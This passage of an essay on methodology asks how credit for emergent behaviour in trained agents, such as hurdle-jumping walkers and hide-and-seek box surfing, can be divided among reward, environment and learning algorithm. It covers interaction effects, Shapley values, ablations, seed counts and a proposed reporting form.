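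Neither proposal settles who deserves the credit. Suppose a designer gives a walker 100 points for every jump. One still has to run the training to find out whether a particular seed will produce jumping, so the jump may be just as weakly emergent as it would be without that reward, even though the designer asked for it outright. Bedau's definition treats the reward as one more part of the rules. The surprise test does somewhat better, because a jump rewarded with 100 points would surprise few people, but it can't show whether an unrewarded jump came from the terrain, the body or the learning algorithm. Finding that out takes experiments that vary each of them.

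### Why credit does not split into percentages

Suppose, in an invented example, that researchers train walkers under four conditions and count the share of runs in which a certain behaviour appears.

| | Plain terrain | Rich terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | 0% | 30% |
| Shaped reward | 20% | 90% |

The shaped reward raises the rate by 20 percentage points if the researchers add it first, and by 60 if they add it after the rich terrain. The terrain adds 30 points if it comes first and 70 if it comes second. Separately, the two ingredients account for 20 + 30 = 50 points, and the other 40 appear only when both are present.

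Removing ingredients from the full system creates the opposite problem. Without the shaped reward the rate falls by 60 percentage points, and without the rich terrain it falls by 70. Each ablation is correct, but the losses add up to 130 points, while the behaviour appears in only 90% of runs. A researcher who reported the losses as shares of the credit would therefore assign too much credit.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained the difficulty in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006). If two men build a wall by laying bricks, counting each man's bricks measures his contribution. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be an absurd way to measure their contributions. Lewontin was writing about genes and environments, which interact in the same way, so nobody can say how many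 inches of a man's height come from each.

The effects of some causes do add up. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010) gives the example of a particle acted on by both gravity and electricity. Physics has a separate law for each force, so it makes sense to ask which one contributed more to the particle's acceleration, but there are no such separate laws for terrain and reward.

Lewontin also warned that a measure of how much each cause matters depends on the cases in the sample. If every laboratory used rich terrain, changing the reward would move the rate between 30% and 90%, and the reward would look decisive. On plain terrain, the same change would move it only between 0% and 20%. He thought researchers should study the whole table of outcomes for each combination of causes, which geneticists call the norm of reaction. For the walkers, this means publishing all four rates.

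People who want a single number for each ingredient often use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group of players' winnings. It averages an ingredient's contribution over every possible order of adding the ingredients. The reward gets (20 + 60)/2 = 40 points and the terrain gets (30 + 70)/2 = 50, which add up to 90.

This average assumes that each order deserves equal weight, so it splits the 40 joint points evenly. Nothing in the four rates supports that choice. The average also depends on which ingredients the researchers list. Suppose they add the learning algorithm as a third ingredient, and the behaviour never appears without training. The same calculation now gives the algorithm about 38 points, the terrain 28 and the reward 23. The reward's share has fallen from 40 to 23, although the experimental results are the same.

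An equal split makes more sense in law. In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) consider a worker who smoked, breathed in asbestos and developed lung cancer. The risk is 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking, 0.67% with asbestos and 4.51% with both. Their formula assigns about 52% of the responsibility to smoking, 46% to asbestos and the rest to the worker's background risk. Applied to the four rates for the walkers, the formula gives the same 40 and 50 points as the Shapley value.

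Luo and colleagues justify the equal split by "symmetry and fairness". Fairness matters when a court divides damages between two companies, but it doesn't apply to a reward function. Their formula also assumes that neither exposure ever prevents the disease. For agents, this would mean assuming that a shaped reward never prevents the behaviour in a run that would otherwise have produced it, but Booth and colleagues' experts wrote several rewards that could.

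Their analysis also shows that the four rates don't determine exactly how many runs needed both ingredients. Between 0 and 20 runs in every 100 might have produced the behaviour with either ingredient alone, and depending on that number, between 40 and 60 needed both. Epidemiologists can't observe the same worker with and without asbestos exposure, but researchers can run the same seed under all four conditions and count the runs of each kind. The count would still be only a rough guide, because a small change to the terrain also changes all later random events in the run.

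Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, recommends reporting the range of defensible answers. Each cause should get at least its separate effect, and the joint effect can be divided between them in any way, so the reward gets between 20 and 60 points and the terrain between 30 and 70. The ranges shrink to single numbers only when there is no joint effect. Weitze adds that a wide range need not make decisions harder. A designer who wants the behaviour should keep both the reward and the rich terrain. One who wants to prevent it should remove both, or just the rich terrain if only one can be removed, because that leaves a rate of 20% instead of 30%.

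It may be simplest to avoid talking about amounts of causation. Baron, Beebee and colleagues argue in *How Much Did Each of the Authors Contribute?* that whenever people want causation to come in degrees, some other feature of the world already serves their purpose, and they can refer to it directly. For the walkers, "the shaped reward raised the rate from 30% to 90% on rich terrain" is more informative than "the reward deserves 44% of the credit", and it doesn't require an agreed rule for dividing credit.

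### What each experiment can show

This wording assumes a practical idea of cause. Boschetti and Gray, in *A Turing test for emergence*, follow the biologist Howard Pattee in connecting causes with control. Malaria depends on the laws of physics as well as on a parasite, but people call the parasite the cause because they can do something about it. Similarly, crediting an ingredient of training with a behaviour means claiming that people could change the behaviour by changing that ingredient. All but the last of the following experiments test a claim of this kind, and the last tests a claim about people.

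| Experiment | What it can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a reward term | Whether the behaviour depends on that term | The term may only have sped up learning, so a longer run might manage without it |
| Use a constant or random reward | What the environment, the starting policy and the learning algorithm produce without information about the task | A constant reward can still favour long episodes |
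| Replace the learner | Whether the behaviour depends on one algorithm | The new algorithm may fail because nobody tuned it |
| Change the body or the objects | Whether the behaviour depends on a particular affordance | A new body may need different training settings |
| Repeat over seeds | How often the behaviour appears | A few runs can easily all succeed, or all fail, by chance |
| Record predictions | Whether people who knew the design expected the behaviour | A vague prediction fits almost any result |

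If dying ends the episode, a constant reward favours staying alive, as in Breakout. Researchers who want a reward without information about the task should therefore also fix the length of the episodes. A random reward does not rule out improvement either, since a language model trained with one got better at mathematics because of a detail in the learning algorithm. Replacing the learning algorithm is most informative when the behaviour still appears, as walking did with random search.

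The number of seeds limits what any of these experiments can show. If a behaviour's true rate were only 37%, it would still appear in all three runs of an experiment about one time in twenty. By the same standard, ten successes out of ten rule out rates below about 74%, and a hundred out of a hundred rule out rates below 97%. Likewise, if the behaviour never appears in ten runs without a certain reward term, its true rate without the term could still be as high as 26%, so it would be premature to claim that the behaviour "requires" the term.

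Researchers also learn more if they test ingredients in combination. In the invented example, removing one ingredient at a time from the finished system gives the rates of 20% and 30%, but leaves out the walker trained with neither ingredient. If that walker also showed the behaviour in 20% of runs, instead of 0%, the shaped reward would be adding nothing on plain terrain. Testing every combination takes four conditions with two ingredients and 64 with six, so in practice researchers have to choose the combinations that matter most to their claim.

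Predictions are easy to collect. Before training starts, the researchers could give the reward formula and the environment's code to ten people outside the project and ask what the agents will do. The answers have to be specific enough to be wrong. "The hiders will lock the ramps before they build" meets that standard, but "the agents will use the boxes" would have fitted most of what happened in hide-and-seek. If two of the ten predicted surfing, the researchers could not call it unforeseeable, although it might still have been hard for the agents to find. The researchers would also need to publish the failed predictions, because a list of surprises means little unless readers know how many predictions were made.

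### A sudden jump in the score

All of these experiments need a rule for deciding whether the behaviour has appeared, and that rule can affect the conclusion. A parallel dispute about language models shows how. Researchers have often called a language model's ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, particularly if it seems to appear suddenly as models grow. "Emergent" here refers to the effect of model size, not to whether anybody specified the behaviour.

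*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the sudden appearance of these abilities often comes from how people score the answers. Suppose a task has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently.

| Accuracy on each digit | Share of answers with all ten digits right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
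| 99% | 90% |

An ability that improves steadily when scored by the number of correct digits seems to appear suddenly when only perfect answers count. Schaeffer and his co-authors also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks just by choosing a suitable measure.

Their argument is strong against the claim that the model must have changed abruptly inside. It is weaker against the claim that users get something new, because a telephone number with one wrong digit is useless. The same choice of measure arises with agents. If a researcher counts a hurdle as jumped only when the walker lands on its feet, jumping may seem to appear suddenly, even though the walker has been hopping higher for millions of training steps.

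In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) drew on complexity science to argue that a claim of emergence needs evidence that a simpler, higher-level description can replace the detailed one. A jump in the score or a surprising result is not enough. Their requirement is close to Berenstain's demand for compressibility. For the walker, such evidence might be that a few quantities inside the network, such as the distance to the next hurdle, predict the walker's leg movements without the rest of the network. Few of the well-known claims about trained agents come with such evidence.

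### A short form for reporting

Researchers can make most claims of emergence checkable by reporting six things.

- **Reward:** every term, and whether any of them describes the behaviour.
- **Affordances:** the objects, actions and physical rules that make the behaviour possible.
- **Tuning:** how many rewards and environments the researchers tried, and what they were aiming for.
- **Seeds:** how many runs they did, and in how many the behaviour appeared.
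- **Predictions:** what people expected before training.
- **Ablations:** which changes made the behaviour disappear, and which did not.

The abstract of Heess and colleagues' paper claims that their agents learn to run, jump, crouch and turn "without explicit reward-based guidance". With this form, the claim might read as follows:

> Simulated bodies that earned reward mainly for forward speed learned to jump over hurdles, crouch under platforms and turn between walls. No reward term favoured these movements, but the courses left few other ways forward, and the agents received the heights of the ground ahead. The walker's reward also favoured an upright torso at a set height, and we did not test the walker without those terms. We took the rewards from earlier work without careful tuning. The walker's skills appeared across seeds, while the humanoid's gait varied. We recorded no predictions.

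The revised version keeps the claim about jumping but drops the one about running, which the posture terms may have influenced. The last sentence is accurate only if the researchers wrote down no predictions. If they did, it should include them.

Baker and colleagues' abstract credits the strategies in hide-and-seek to competition between agents, a simple objective and standard learning algorithms at a large scale. A fuller version might be:

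> We rewarded two teams for hiding or seeking and penalised them for leaving the play area. In self-play, they went through six stages of strategy. No reward term concerned objects, but we supplied movable boxes and ramps, locks that the other team could not undo, and time for the hiders to prepare. We had predicted shelters but not box surfing, which was possible because agents in our environment can apply a movement force even when they are off the ground. Without walls and random variation in the arena, the agents reached only two stages, and with small batches they did not reach ramp defence in the episodes we allowed.

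The complete version should also give the number of seeds that reached surfing and the number of arenas the researchers tried first. Few journals would allow an abstract that long for each claim. If there is room for only one extra sentence, it is probably most useful to name the change that made the behaviour disappear, because this tells readers what else they need to reproduce the result.

### Would strict wording leave nothing emergent?

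A critic could object that if researchers list everything they supplied, the behaviour will always follow from the list. Boschetti and Gray give a good reason to think so. They argue that a computer model's output is already implicit in its code and input, just as Pythagoras' theorem follows inevitably from Euclid's axioms, so running the program transforms information but creates none. By that standard, nothing that happens in a simulated arena is new, and the word "emergent" would have no use there.

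The objection is right that a full list of ingredients, including the random seed, would determine the result of a simulated training run. But the reporting form is meant to separate what people wrote down from what they left for training to find, not to show that they contributed nothing. A result can be implicit in a set of rules even if nobody specified it or could have foreseen it. Boschetti and Gray accept this when they say that a model's output helps people see consequences of their own code that they could not envisage. They also count the moving patterns in the Game of Life as a form of emergence, but they deny that a program can produce a stronger form, in which new structures have causes and effects of their own.

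Under strict wording, fewer behaviours count as emergent. Box surfing still does, because no reward term favoured it, the designers did not foresee it, and the agents needed hundreds of millions of episodes to find it. Hurdle-jumping counts in the weaker sense that nobody specified the jump, although most people who saw the course would have expected one. Foot-lifting does not count when a humanoid's designers rewarded it for lifting its feet, even though learning to balance while doing so may have been the harder achievement.
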